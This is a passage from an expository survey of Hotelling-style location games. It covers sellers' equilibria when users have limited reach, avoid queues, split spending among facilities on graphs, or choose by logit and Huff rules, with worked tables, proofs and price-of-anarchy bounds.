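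On the classic street, a seller who moves towards her rival keeps all the users behind her. When users will only travel a limited distance, a seller who moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ towards her rival loses the users in a strip of width $\varepsilon$ at her outer edge, who are now too far away. She gains the users in a strip only half as wide at the midpoint between the sellers. She therefore stops where the density of users at her outer edge is half the density at the midpoint.

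Let $\kappa$ be the distance from the peak at which the density has fallen to half its peak value. If the reach $r$ is at least $\kappa$, both sellers stand at the peak in equilibrium. If $r$ is between $\kappa/2$ and $\kappa$, they stand on opposite sides of the peak, each at a distance $\kappa - r$ from it. If $r$ is at most $\kappa/2$, they stand $2r$ apart, so they never compete for a user. An equilibrium always exists, and it is unique unless $r$ is below $\kappa/2$, when the pair can also stand somewhat off-centre.

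For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one kilometre, $\kappa$ is about 1.18 kilometres.

| Reach (km) | Sellers' distance from the peak (km) | Users served | Most that two sellers could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 76% | 89% |
| 1.18 | 0 | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | 0 | 95% | nearly 100% |

The first row gives the symmetric equilibrium. From the second row to the third, users become willing to travel almost 50% farther, but the sellers serve no new users. In this range each seller's outer edge stays at $\kappa$, so the sellers move closer together as their reach grows. The proof that the price of anarchy is at most 2 also works for this rule, because a user without a seller goes to any seller who comes into reach, whichever rule applies.

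Downs had suggested that parties would keep apart if extremists abstained. In this model, parties keep apart only if a party at the centre would be acceptable to less than about 76 per cent of a normally distributed electorate.

Fournier and colleagues also compare the sellers' locations with those that are best for users after travel costs are deducted. In their example, with a normal distribution and a cost proportional to distance, the two coincide at only one value of the reach. Below that value the sellers are too far apart, and above it they are too close together.

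When users are spread evenly along a street of length 1 and their reach $r$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the two sellers stand at $r$ and $1-r$ in equilibrium, each just close enough to serve the users at her end of the street. Everyone is served throughout this range, but the average walk grows with the reach. On a one-kilometre street, it is 125 metres when the reach is 250 metres, which is the shortest average possible with two sellers, and 250 metres when the reach is 500 metres.

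### Three sellers under both rules

Suppose three sellers with reach 1/4 stand at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 on a street of length 1 with evenly spread users. If users split evenly among the sellers in reach, the left seller has the first quarter of the street to herself and shares the second quarter with the middle seller, so her share is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If users go to the nearest seller in reach, she gets everyone up to 3/8, the midpoint between her and the middle seller. The three shares are 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 under both rules.

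The table lists every move for the left and the middle seller. The right seller's moves mirror those of the left.

| Move | Share if users split evenly | Share if users go to the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Left seller stays at 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| to a point between 0 and 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| to a point between 1/4 and 1/2 | falls from 0.375 to 0.208 | falls from 0.375 to 0.25 |
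| to the middle seller's spot | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| to a point between 1/2 and 3/4 | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| to the right seller's spot | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| to a point beyond 3/4 | falls from 0.208 to 0.125 | falls from 0.25 to 0.125 |
| Middle seller stays at 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| to any point from 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| to a point nearer either end | falls from 0.25 to 0.125 | falls from 0.25 to 0.125 |

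No seller can raise her share by moving, so the placement is a pure equilibrium under both rules. On the classic street, the left seller would move next to the middle one and take almost half of the users. Here, she would lose users at the left end by moving, because they will only travel so far.

The sellers are equally well off under either rule, but users walk farther when they pick a seller at random. On a street one kilometre long, they walk 125 metres on average, compared with 94 metres when they go to the nearest seller.

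A reach of 1/4 is also the longest at which three sellers have a pure equilibrium if users go to the nearest seller. With a longer reach, the outer sellers again have to stand at $r$ and $1-r$, for the same reason as with two sellers. The middle seller then gets half of the distance between them, $1/2 - r$, but she could get almost $r$ by moving just outside one of them, which is more when $r$ is above 1/4. Placements in which two or three sellers share a spot also fail, because at least one seller can always gain by moving. If users split evenly instead, an equilibrium exists for three sellers at every reach.

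### Users who differ in how far they will go

Users probably differ in how far they will travel. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (Cohen and Peleg, 2019) models users who are evenly spread and whose maximum travel distances are drawn at random from the same distribution. Each user goes to the nearest seller within her maximum distance. Let $G(t)$ be the fraction of users willing to travel a distance of at least $t$.

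The result for two sellers resembles that of Fournier and colleagues. Both sellers stand in the middle of the street if at least half of the users will travel half its length, and otherwise they stand apart.

With three or more sellers, only one placement can be an equilibrium. On the classic street, a seller between two rivals gets the same share anywhere in the gap. Here she prefers its exact centre, because users further away are less likely to come, and at the centre fewer of her users are far from her. All gaps between neighbours must therefore have the same width $b$, and the two end sellers must stand at the same distance $a$ from the ends. If an end seller moves inward by $\varepsilon$, she adds a strip of users at distance $a$ behind her, of whom $G(a)$ will come, and gives up a strip half as wide at distance $b/2$ in front. So in equilibrium

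$$G(a) = \tfrac12\, G(b/2), \qquad 2a + (n-1)b = 1.$$

Two sellers can no longer share a spot, because either would do better in the middle of the gap beside them. Every equilibrium of the classic street depends on such pairs. If reach is equally likely to take any value from zero to the length of the street, the two equations give $b = 0$, and there is no equilibrium with more than two sellers. Limited reach can therefore remove equilibria as well as create them. For example, four sellers would settle in pairs at the quarter points if users went any distance, but they have no equilibrium here. Cohen and Peleg point out that Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz had studied the same distribution of reach with users who may skip over the nearest seller. That game has a potential function, so it always has an equilibrium.

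An equilibrium does exist when most users have a short enough reach. Suppose $G(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, so that the average reach is $1/\lambda$. The equilibrium can fail only if an inner seller gains by jumping into the stretch beyond an end seller. Cohen and Peleg rule this out when $\lambda \ge 1.39 + 1.24n$, but their derivation has a wrong exponent near the end, and correcting it gives $\lambda \ge 1.39 + 0.86n$. For three sellers, the average reach can then be at most about a quarter of the street, almost the same limit as when all users have the same reach. At $\lambda = 4$ the sellers stand at about 0.28, 0.50 and 0.72, and nearly a third of the users stay at home.

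Cohen and Peleg also consider users whose reach to the left is independent of their reach to the right. Their example is voters whose news sources expose them to only one side of the political spectrum. Such a voter may skip the nearest candidate and choose one further away in the other direction. With exponential reach on each side, the condition for an equilibrium becomes about $\lambda \ge 1.05 + 0.59n$, so an equilibrium can exist with a longer average reach, up to about 0.36 of the street for three sellers. The same mathematics applies to a road that breaks at random points, where users can visit only the sellers on their own side of every break.

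### When reach grows without limit

When users go to the nearest seller and will all travel up to the same distance, the game is the classic one if that distance is at least the length of the street. Three sellers have no pure equilibrium in the classic game.

If every user can reach all $n$ sellers wherever they stand, and users split evenly among them, every placement is an equilibrium, even one with all the sellers at one end of the street. Each seller always gets $1/n$ of the users and cannot change her share by moving. The potential function equals $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ at every placement, so every placement maximises it.

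Everyone is served here, so the price of anarchy measured by participation is 1, but users may still walk further than they need to. If all the sellers on a one-kilometre street are at one end, users walk 500 metres on average. Putting all the sellers in the middle halves this to 250 metres, the lowest average possible when users pick a seller at random. If users went to the nearest seller, a planner would put three sellers at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the way along the street, and the average walk would be 83 metres. When users pick at random, the same placement gives an average of 324 metres, because they often walk past a nearby shop to a distant one.

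## Users who avoid queues

Users who split evenly among the sellers in reach ignore how many others do the same. If users instead dislike waiting, each user's best choice depends on what the others choose, and the game has two stages. The players first place their facilities. The users then choose among them until nobody would be better off at a different one, which is a user equilibrium. A player considering a move has to work out the user equilibrium that would follow.

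### Travel time plus waiting time

Kohlberg (1983), in *Equilibrium store locations when consumers minimize travel time plus waiting time*, added queues to the street with evenly spread users and fixed prices. The wait at a shop grows with the shop's share. In the simplest version it grows in proportion, so a user at $z$ who goes to seller $i$ at $x_i$ bears the cost

$$|x_i - z| + a\,s_i .$$

The number $a$ is the weight of waiting relative to walking. If $a = 1$, queueing behind everyone on the street is as bad as walking its whole length. If $a = 0$, this is the classic game.

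The shares follow from the users who are indifferent between two neighbouring sellers. Suppose two sellers stand at $x_1 < x_2$ and the border between their users lies at a point $z$ between them. The left seller's share is then $z$ and the right seller's is $1-z$, so the user at the border is indifferent when

$$z - x_1 + a z = x_2 - z + a(1-z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + a}{2 + 2a}.$$

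With sellers at 0.2 and 0.6, the classic border is at 0.4. With $a = 1$ it is at 0.45, because the left seller's shorter queue draws some users who live closer to the right seller. With more sellers, each pair of neighbours has its own border equation, and Kohlberg showed that the shares are unique for every placement.

Queues also remove the jumps in the sellers' shares. In the classic game, a seller just to the right of a rival at 0.3 gets almost 0.7 of the users, but only 0.5 at the rival's own spot. With $a = 1$, a seller at 0.301 gets only 0.5005. If she had everyone to her right, her queue would be more than twice as long as her rival's, and most of those users would be willing to walk another 0.001 to avoid it. Her share therefore changes continuously with her position, and her best position is about 0.433, where she gets 0.567 of the users.

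At that position she stands exactly at the border of her own stretch of users, as does any outermost seller who has made her best move. If the leftmost seller stood to the left of her border, a step towards it would shorten the walk for users there, and more of them would come until the longer queue cancelled the shorter walk. If she stood to the right of it, a step back would also bring her more users. With two sellers, both must stand at the single border between them. Their queues and shares are then equal, so the border is in the middle of the street. Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2015), in *Waiting in the queue on Hotelling's Main Street*, calculate that a seller who leaves the middle for a point $x$ to its left gets a share of $(2x+1+2a)/(4+4a)$, which is less than half. Two sellers therefore have the same equilibrium as in the classic game, whatever the weight of waiting.

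### Why three sellers never settle

Smooth shares do not guarantee an equilibrium for three sellers. When $a = 1$ and the sellers are at 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625, each of the outer two is at her border.

| Middle seller's position | Left seller's share | Middle seller's share | Right seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.43 | 0.325 | 0.270 | 0.405 |

The middle seller wins 0.05 of the users from the left seller by stepping to the left, and loses only 0.03 to the right one. The users she wins live on the far side of the left seller. They all have the same extra distance to walk to reach her, so only her lengthening queue limits how many come. The users she loses live between her and the right seller. As the border between their users moves toward her, it reaches people who live closer to her, so the losses soon stop. A step to the right would work equally well.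 Kohlberg proved that with more than two sellers, no placement with every seller at a different spot is an equilibrium.

Two of the three sellers cannot be at the same spot in equilibrium either. With $a = 1$, the only candidate, apart from its mirror image, has two sellers at 0.25 and one at 0.5, with market shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If one of the two sellers at 0.25 moves to 0.32, her share rises to 0.27.

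### Even numbers of sellers

Kohlberg concluded that no equilibrium exists for more than two sellers, assuming that sellers never share a location in equilibrium. That assumption is true for three sellers, but Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen (2018) showed in *Hotelling's location model with negative network externalities* that it is false for four and six.

With four sellers, two stand together in the middle and the other two stand alone on either side. Each seller on the left half of the street is at the inner end of the stretch she serves. The user at the leftmost seller's door is indifferent between queueing there and walking on to the middle, and that walk is as long as the stretch that one member of the middle pair serves. Hence

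$$a s_1 = s_2 + a s_2,$$

and the outer seller's share is $(1+a)/a$ times that of the seller in the middle. With $a = 9$, the sellers are at about 0.263, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.737. The outer two get 26.3 per cent of the users each and the inner two get 23.7 per cent. Six sellers follow the same pattern, with a single pair in the middle and shares that shrink by the same factor from each seller to the next one inwards.

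These equilibria exist only if users care a lot about queues. Otherwise, a seller in the middle gains by moving to the outside. For four sellers, $a$ must be at least $4 + 2\sqrt5$, or about 8.47. At that value, an extra 12 per cent of all users in the queue is as bad as walking the whole street. For six sellers, $a$ must be at least 29.9, and the equivalent share of users is 3.3 per cent. Peters and colleagues also proved that three and five sellers have no equilibrium for any positive $a$. They conjecture that an equilibrium exists exactly when the number of sellers is even and $a$ is large enough.

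The classic equilibrium for four sellers, with a pair at 1/4 and a pair at 3/4, fails if users care about queues even slightly. A seller who leaves her pair for the middle still gets 0.25 when users ignore queues, but she gets 0.26 when $a = 1$.

Everyone walks towards the centre in the new equilibria, so the average walk is about twice as long as it needs to be. With four sellers and $a = 9$, the average walk is 0.125 of the street's length, and a planner could reduce it to 0.0625. But most of the users' cost is waiting, which is almost as low as it can be because the shares are nearly equal, so their total cost is only 3 per cent above the minimum.

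Sellers may also differ in how fast they serve, so each has her own $a_i$, which is higher for slower sellers. Two sellers with different speeds never have an equilibrium, because both would have to stand at the border between their users, and a slower seller who shares a spot with a faster one does better elsewhere. Three sellers can have an equilibrium if two are equally fast and the third's $a_i$ is at least 2 higher. For example, if the fast sellers have no queues and the third has $a_3 = 2$, the fast pair stands at 0.4 and the slow seller at 0.8, where she keeps the users beyond her, a fifth of the total. A slower seller can also get more users than a faster one. In an example with two sellers who have no queues and two with $a_i$ of $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $4\tfrac{2}{5}$, the slowest seller gets 11.3 per cent of the users and the next slowest 10.6 per cent, because the slowest is alone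 at one end of the street.

### Predicting without an equilibrium

In *Rationalizable Behavior in the Hotelling Model with Waiting Costs*, van Sloun (2025) replaces equilibrium with a weaker requirement, rationalizability, for two sellers of different speeds and for three equally fast sellers. Each seller's location must be a best reply to locations her rivals might choose, those locations must be best replies to locations their own rivals might choose, and so on. Unlike in an equilibrium, the sellers' guesses about one another may be wrong.

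When two sellers have unequal speeds, the same two locations remain for both of them. If $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 3$, these are 1/3 and 2/3. The faster seller gets 3/4 of the users when both choose the same location and 2/3 when they choose different ones. She therefore wants to match her rival, who wants to avoid a match, so one of them would always gain by switching. The two locations are further apart the more the speeds differ, and they merge in the middle when the speeds are equal.

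The method is much less precise for three equal sellers, because every point between $(1+a)/(4+3a)$ and $(3+2a)/(4+3a)$ survives. As $a$ approaches zero, this interval becomes the middle half of the street, the same stretch from which sellers choose in Shaked's mixed equilibrium. As $a$ grows, the interval shrinks, but only towards the middle third, so the prediction remains imprecise. It shrinks because users who mind queues are harder to win by setting up next to a rival, which gives sellers less reason to follow one another outwards.

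### Placements that are almost stable

*From Hotelling to Load Balancing* (Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues, 2019) studies approximate equilibria, in which sellers ignore small gains, on the grounds that people rarely move for a tiny improvement. Users still choose whichever seller is best for them. The paper analyses the classic placement, where sellers stand in evenly spaced pairs, with one alone if the number is odd. This placement is an exact equilibrium if users care only about distance. It is also exact if they care only about queues, since every seller then gets an equal share wherever she stands.

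Between these extremes, the placement is nearly stable. For four to ten sellers, Feldotto and colleagues proved that no seller can raise her share by more than 8.66 per cent by moving, however much weight users give to waiting. For larger even numbers the figure is about 8 per cent, but the proof relies on a conjecture about which seller can gain the most by moving. For larger odd numbers the figure comes only from simulations.

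The case of three sellers is again difficult. Feldotto and colleagues find a placement from which no seller can gain more than about 28 per cent by moving, and this is the best possible bound when users ignore queues. In that case, sellers at 0.281, 0.5 and 0.719 reach the bound. The middle seller gets a share of 0.219 and could get 0.281 by moving just outside an outer seller. Each outer seller gets 0.390 and could get almost 0.5 by moving next to the middle one.

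Evenly spaced single sellers are the best placement for users, but sellers would have to be far more tolerant to accept it. If users care little about queues, an end seller can move up to her neighbour and raise her share by almost 50 per cent. Pairs cost users less than one might expect. With an even number of sellers, each pair placement gives everyone the same queue, so users lose only through extra walking, and their total cost is

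$$\frac{2+4a}{1+4a}$$

times the minimum. This ratio is 2 when $a = 0$, the classic price of anarchy, and falls to 1.2 when $a = 1$.

With four sellers, exact equilibria exist only when $a = 0$ or $a > 8.47$. For values of $a$ in between, if two sellers locate at each quarter point, none can gain more than 9 per cent by moving.

### Queues without distances

Feldotto and colleagues also show that the users' equilibrium on the street minimises the total distance walked plus $a/2$ times the sum of the squared shares. If users care only whether a facility is within reach, the equilibrium minimises just the sum of squares, and the game becomes much easier to solve.

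Krogmann and colleagues solved this game in 2021. The map is a directed graph. At each vertex lives a user with a given amount to spend, and arrows show which other vertices she is willing to visit. Players may open a facility at any vertex. A user can divide her spending among the facilities within her reach, and she tries to keep the longest queue she joins as short as possible. The length of a facility's queue is the total spending there, called its load. The load is also the player's payoff, so players want the long queues that users try to avoid.

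In a user equilibrium, each user spends only at the least loaded facilities she can reach. In the paper's small example, four players open facilities, and the users have 6 units to spend in total. One user has 2 units and can reach the yellow, green and red facilities.

| Facility | From the user with 2 units | From other users | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Green | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
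| Red | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The user with 2 units gives most of them to yellow, which has no other customers, so that all three of her queues are equal. Blue's queue is longer because its customers cannot reach a shorter one. This placement is not an equilibrium for the players, because red would gain by moving to blue's site. The two facilities would then split 3 units equally, and red would get 3/2 instead of its current 4/3. With the same users, there is an equilibrium in which all four facilities have a load of 3/2.

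A player planning such a move needs to know that it can lead to only one set of loads. The proof uses the sum of the squared loads. Suppose a user spends money at a facility with load 3 although another in her reach has load 1. Shifting half a unit changes the loads to 2.5 and 1.5 and lowers the sum of squares from 10 to 8.5. When the sum is at its minimum, no user can make such a shift, so the users are in equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium minimizes the sum, because any local minimum of the sum is also a global one.

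Every user equilibrium gives the same loads, although individual users may divide their money differently. Suppose two equilibria had different loads, such as 1 and 3 in one and 3 and 1 in the other. If each user spent the average of what they spend in the two, the loads would be 2 and 2, and the sum of squared loads would be 8 instead of 10. Neither could then be an equilibrium, because every user equilibrium minimises that sum.

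Krogmann and colleagues also give a fast way to calculate the loads. Each group of facilities has a ratio, which is the total spending of the users who can reach at least one of them divided by the number of facilities in the group. In the group with the lowest ratio, each facility's load equals that ratio. In the example, this group is yellow, green and red, which share 4 units equally. The algorithm then removes the group and its users and repeats the calculation for the rest. The number of groups is enormous, but a standard method for finding the largest flow through a network finds the right one quickly. A player can therefore check every site on the map, whereas on Kohlberg's street she has to solve a system of equations for each possible move.

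### Why the players settle

A pure equilibrium always exists in this game. To prove this, we list the loads from smallest to largest and compare the lists in dictionary order, much as in the argument for rings with the gaps between sellers. When a player makes a profitable move, some other facilities may lose users. Users switch to the mover's facility only while its queue is no longer than the one they leave, so any facility that loses load still has at least as much as the mover now has. Every load that was below the mover's new load therefore stays the same or rises, and the mover's own load rises, so the new list comes later in dictionary order.

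In the example, the list changes from 4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 2 to four loads of 3/2. The total is still 6 and blue has lost a quarter of its load, but the smallest entry is larger. Since there are finitely many placements, players who keep making profitable moves one after another must eventually stop, and they stop at a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The price of anarchy, measured by participation, is at most 2. The proof is the same as for sellers with limited reach. It does not depend on how users choose among several facilities, and requires only that a user with no facility in reach spends all her money at the first one to arrive. Krogmann and colleagues therefore prove the bound for any user behaviour that meets this condition.

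The lower bound comes from the same kind of example as on the street, where all the sellers crowd into one busy stretch. Here the busy site is slightly more attractive, so crowding is the only equilibrium. If 301 users can reach the busy site and a different 100 can reach each of two quiet sites, three players who share the busy site get 100⅓ users each, and a player at a quiet site always gains by joining them. With $k$ players, the ratio approaches $2 - 1/k$ as the numbers of users grow, and the price of stability is just as high because there is no other equilibrium. Computing the best placement is NP-hard in general.

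The bound also depends on players moving first. *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025) studies a related game in which both sides choose at once and the price of anarchy can be as large as the number of users.

### Users who count their total waiting time

Minimizing a user's longest queue is not quite the same as minimizing her total waiting time. Suppose a user has 2 units to spend and can reach two facilities, one empty and one where users with no alternative spend 1 unit. To keep her longest queue as short as possible, she spends 1.5 units at the empty facility and 0.5 at the other, so both loads are 1.5.

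Her total waiting time is the sum, over the facilities, of what she spends at each multiplied by its load. To minimise it, she spends 1.25 at one facility and 0.75 at the other, which gives loads of 1.25 and 1.75. She doesn't equalise the queues because each extra unit she spends at a facility also lengthens the wait for everything else she spends there. An even split would give loads of 1 and 2, so her loads fall between those produced by the other two rules.

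Pure equilibria always exist under both of those rules, but not always under the one in between. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2022) proved this in *Strategic Facility Location with Clients That Minimize Total Waiting Time* with an example of four towns in a row and two players. From west to east, towns A, B, C and D have 3, 2, 7 and 1 units to spend. Each town's users shop at home or in the next town east. The table compares the three rules when one player is in C and the other in D.

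| How users divide their spending | Load in C | Load in D | Best alternative for the player in C | Best alternative for the player in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| To shorten their longest queue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| To minimise total waiting | 5.25 | 4.75 | 5 | 5 |

Under the first two rules, neither player can gain by moving. Under the third, the player in D gains by moving to B, where she gets 5. The player in C, who now has 7, then moves to D for 8, and the player in B moves to C for 5.25. The players are back in C and D with their roles exchanged, and the cycle starts again. No other pair of towns is stable either.

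The users' own equilibrium is still unique, and a computer can find it quickly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the players' choice of sites. Krogmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether the players have an equilibrium is NP-hard. Their proof combines copies of the four towns with a difficult puzzle on another graph. If the puzzle has a solution, enough players find good sites elsewhere that only one stays in each copy. If it has none, two players end up in the same copy and keep moving in response to each other.

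As with the video producers who choose topics, a reasonable number of moves leads to a placement that is almost stable if users split evenly. Krogmann and colleagues show that this placement is also an approximate equilibrium when users minimise total waiting, since no player can improve by more than a factor of about 3 by moving.

The factor comes from the ratio of the largest load to the smallest. Under even splitting, the largest is at most about twice the smallest, since a player can always move to another player's location and get half of that player's load. The ratio stays within this limit when users start to minimise total waiting, because they move spending from crowded facilities to quiet ones. A player who moves and ends up with the largest load has at most doubled her own. Otherwise, some other facility has a larger load. That facility had at most twice the mover's old load and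 gained at most the load she gave up by leaving, so the mover now has at most three times her old load.

This guarantee is weak, since a shopkeeper who could triple her trade would move. In the worst known example for this method, a player can double her load by moving, and Krogmann and colleagues conjecture that 2 is the true limit.

### Users who cannot split

*Equilibria in Two-Stage Facility Location with Atomic Clients* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2024) studies users who spend everything at one facility, like a person choosing a restaurant for the evening, but who may choose it at random. Each user adds the same amount to the queue wherever she goes, so she picks a facility where the other users spend least.

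A placement no longer determines the loads. Suppose two facilities are open, and two users, with 3 units and 1 unit to spend, can reach both. If they go to different facilities, neither wants to switch, and the loads are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. If each user picks a facility by tossing a fair coin, the expected loads are 2 and 2, and again neither has a reason to change. A player can no longer work out a site's value from the map alone, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium has to specify which user equilibrium follows each possible placement.

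Krogmann and colleagues prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists if all users have the same amount to spend. They start from the loads in the game where users can split and round them to whole users. If three users should divide equally between two facilities, one facility gets two users and the other gets one. Deciding which facility gets the extra user is difficult because, if users favour a location that changes with the placement of the facilities, two players can keep moving forever to win that user.

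The proof avoids this by ranking the players instead of the places. Whenever the rounding leaves a choice, users favour the player who already has the larger load. With this ranking, every profitable move puts the sorted list of loads later in lexicographic order, as in the game with splitting. The proof updates the ranking after each move, which may change who gets the extra users but not the sorted list. The process must therefore end, although nobody knows whether it always ends quickly. The theorem guarantees stability only if users break ties this way, which they have no reason of their own to do.

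If users have different amounts to spend, there may be no equilibrium. Krogmann and colleagues give a two-player example in which, whatever the placement and however users break ties, one player can raise her load by a factor arbitrarily close to the golden ratio, about 1.618. They also prove that, for any smaller factor, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a placement from which no player can raise her load by more than that factor. The proof uses maps on which some players may open only at certain sites, so it does not show whether the problem is as hard when every player can open at any site.

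The only general guarantee is that $k$ players can always choose a placement from which nobody can gain by more than a factor of $k$. To achieve this, all the players open at the site that can attract the most spending, and users choose among them at random. Each player gets $1/k$ of that spending, and no other site could give her more than the full amount. For two players, the smallest factor that can always be guaranteed is therefore between 1.618 and 2. When an exact equilibrium exists, the price of anarchy is again 2, and Krogmann and colleagues show that this bound is tight.

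## Users who choose with some randomness

A seller can rarely be sure which of two shops a person will choose, even when one is closer, because the person may like the bread at the farther shop or have a friend who works there. Under the rules in this section, users are less likely to choose a facility the farther away it is, but they may still choose it. If tastes vary enough, all the sellers locate at the midpoint of the street, even when there are three or more.

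### Logit, Luce and Huff

Under the logit rule, a user at $z$ chooses the facility at $x_i$ with probability

$$p_i(z) = \frac{e^{-|z-x_i|/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{-|z-x_j|/\mu}}.$$

The parameter $\mu$ measures how much individual tastes vary, in units of distance. If one facility is 100 metres closer than another, the odds that a user chooses it over the other are $e^{100/\mu}$ to 1. That is about 1.2 to 1 when $\mu$ is 500 metres, 2.7 to 1 when it is 100 metres and 148 to 1 when it is 20 metres. As $\mu$ goes to 0, the choice approaches the nearest-facility rule, with ties split evenly. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the facilities' shares become equal wherever they stand.

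The formula follows from a model of individual tastes. Each user adds a personal liking for each facility to the disutility of walking there and goes to the facility with the best total. If the likings are independent draws from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones, and the standard deviation of a liking is about $1.28\mu$. Users need not randomize, since the probabilities can come from differences in taste. Anderson (2005) explains in *Product Differentiation* that models of this type treat a person's taste as a draw from a probability distribution, whereas location models usually take the population as given.

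Logit is a case of psychologist Duncan Luce's rule, under which each option has a positive weight and attracts users in proportion to it. The ratio between two facilities' shares of a user therefore doesn't depend on what else is open. Suppose a user splits her trips evenly between a bakery to the east and one to the west, and an equally attractive third opens next door to the eastern one. Under logit, each now gets a third of her trips, so the western bakery loses as many as the eastern one, although the newcomer probably resembles its neighbour more. *Competitive Facility Location under Cross-Nested Logit Customer Choice Model* (2024) relaxes this by sorting the sites into overlapping groups, with closer substitution inside a group. It finds the best sites for one firm without modelling how rivals would respond, as is common in work that uses these rules for planning.

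The geographer David Huff proposed a different weight in the 1960s, attractiveness divided by a power of distance:

$$p_i(z) = \frac{A_i/|z-x_i|^{r}}{\sum_j A_j/|z-x_j|^{r}}.$$

The attractiveness $A_i$ may stand for floor space or quality. *Approximate Resolution of Stochastic Choice-based Discrete Planning* (2024) uses the exponent $r = 2$. With this exponent, a shop of attractiveness 4 at two kilometres has the same weight as a shop of attractiveness 1 at one kilometre, and a user splits her trips evenly between them.

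Proportional shares are essential to Huff's rule. Eiselt's *A Hotelling Model with Differential Weights and Moving Costs* uses the same weights but sends each user to the facility with the largest weight. Two unequal sellers then have no equilibrium. The stronger seller moves to the weaker one's location and takes every user, and the weaker one moves away to where she can keep some. If one seller is twice as attractive as the other and $r = 1$, their moves end up alternating forever between the points 1/3 and 2/3.

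### When the sellers cluster in the middle

Suppose $n$ equally attractive sellers stand together in the middle of a street of length 1. Users are spread evenly along the street and choose by the logit rule, so each seller gets $1/n$ of them. Now one seller moves a small distance $h$ to the left.

1. For users to her left she is now $h$ closer than her rivals, and for users to her right she is $h$ farther away. Her probability of attracting a user changes by about $\pm\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{h}{\mu}$, and these changes cancel because half of the users live on each side.
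2. With three or more sellers, the gains are slightly larger than the losses. If a move doubles the weight of one of three equal sellers for the users on one side, she gets $2/4$ of them instead of $1/3$. If it halves her weight on the other side, she still gets $0.5/2.5$, or $1/5$. The average is 0.35, which is more than 1/3. For a small step this advantage comes to $\frac{(n-1)(n-2)}{2n^3}\cdot\frac{h^2}{\mu^2}$.
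3. The users between her old spot and her new one are not all closer to her. There are $h$ of them, and on average she is no closer to them than before, so step 1 overstated her gain by $h\cdot\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{h}{\mu}$.

Her net gain is therefore

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{h^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{n-2}{2n}-\mu\right).$$

When all the sellers are clustered together, one of them gains from a small move away unless $\mu$, which measures the randomness in users' choices, is at least $(n-2)/(2n)$. This threshold is 0 for two sellers, 1/6 for three, 1/4 for four and 0.4 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as more sellers join. On a street one kilometre long, 1/6 means 167 metres. At that value, a user choosing between two shops picks the one that is 100 metres closer 65 per cent of the time. Ten sellers cluster only if she picks it at most 56 per cent of the time.

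Larger moves do not change the condition. If $\mu$ meets the threshold, a seller's share keeps falling the farther she goes from the middle, so the cluster is a pure equilibrium exactly when $\mu \ge (n-2)/(2n)$. Below the threshold, the gain from moving away grows slowly as $\mu$ falls. The table shows the best move for one of three sellers in the middle.

| $\mu$ | Best distance from the middle | Share after the move |
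|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Just beside the other two | Almost 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.346 |
| 1/6 or more | 0 | 0.333 |

At $\mu = 0.1$ she can raise her share by less than 4 per cent, and a shopkeeper might well not bother.

Huff's rule gives a different result from logit, although people often treat the two as interchangeable. Under Huff's rule, three or more equal sellers at one spot are never in equilibrium, whatever the exponent. The rule depends on the ratio of distances, so however short a seller's move, it doubles or halves her weight for some users who live very close to the shops. The number of these users shrinks in proportion to the length of the move, while the loss from leaving the middle of the street shrinks with the square of that length. For a short enough move, the gain in step 2 therefore exceeds the loss. This happens because the formula gives infinite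 weight to a shop at the user's door, and adding a constant to every distance would remove the effect.

### Clustering with prices

*The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* (De Palma, Thisse and colleagues, 1985) introduced this idea and also let firms choose prices. It showed that $n$ firms locate at the centre and charge more than their marginal cost when tastes vary enough.

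With logit users, sellers at the same spot no longer undercut each other down to cost, because a seller who raises her price slightly loses only some of her customers. Her share $s$ falls at a rate of $s(1-s)/\mu$ per unit of price. Her profit is highest at a price $\mu/(1-s)$ above cost, which is $\mu n/(n-1)$ for $n$ sellers at the same spot. With three sellers and $\mu = 0.5$, the margin is 0.75, the cost of travelling three quarters of the street. *Horizontal Product Differentiation in Varian's Model of Sales* (2017) gives the intuition that each firm can win customers from every point on the line, so moving closer to a rival does not set off severe price competition. Anderson adds that enough variety in tastes restores the price equilibrium that Hotelling's model lacks for some locations.

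These results need tastes that vary for reasons other than location. They do not rescue Hotelling's conclusion for goods that users regard as identical.

### Three sellers when tastes vary less

*On Existence of Location Equilibria in the 3-Firm Hotelling Problem* (De Palma, Ginsburgh and Thisse, 1987) adds varied tastes to the three-firm game, which has no equilibrium on the classic street. Eiselt summarises this paper and the 1985 paper as showing that two facilities never cluster at the centre, regardless of how much tastes vary. That cannot be right for the fixed-price game, where the threshold for two sellers is zero and they always cluster.

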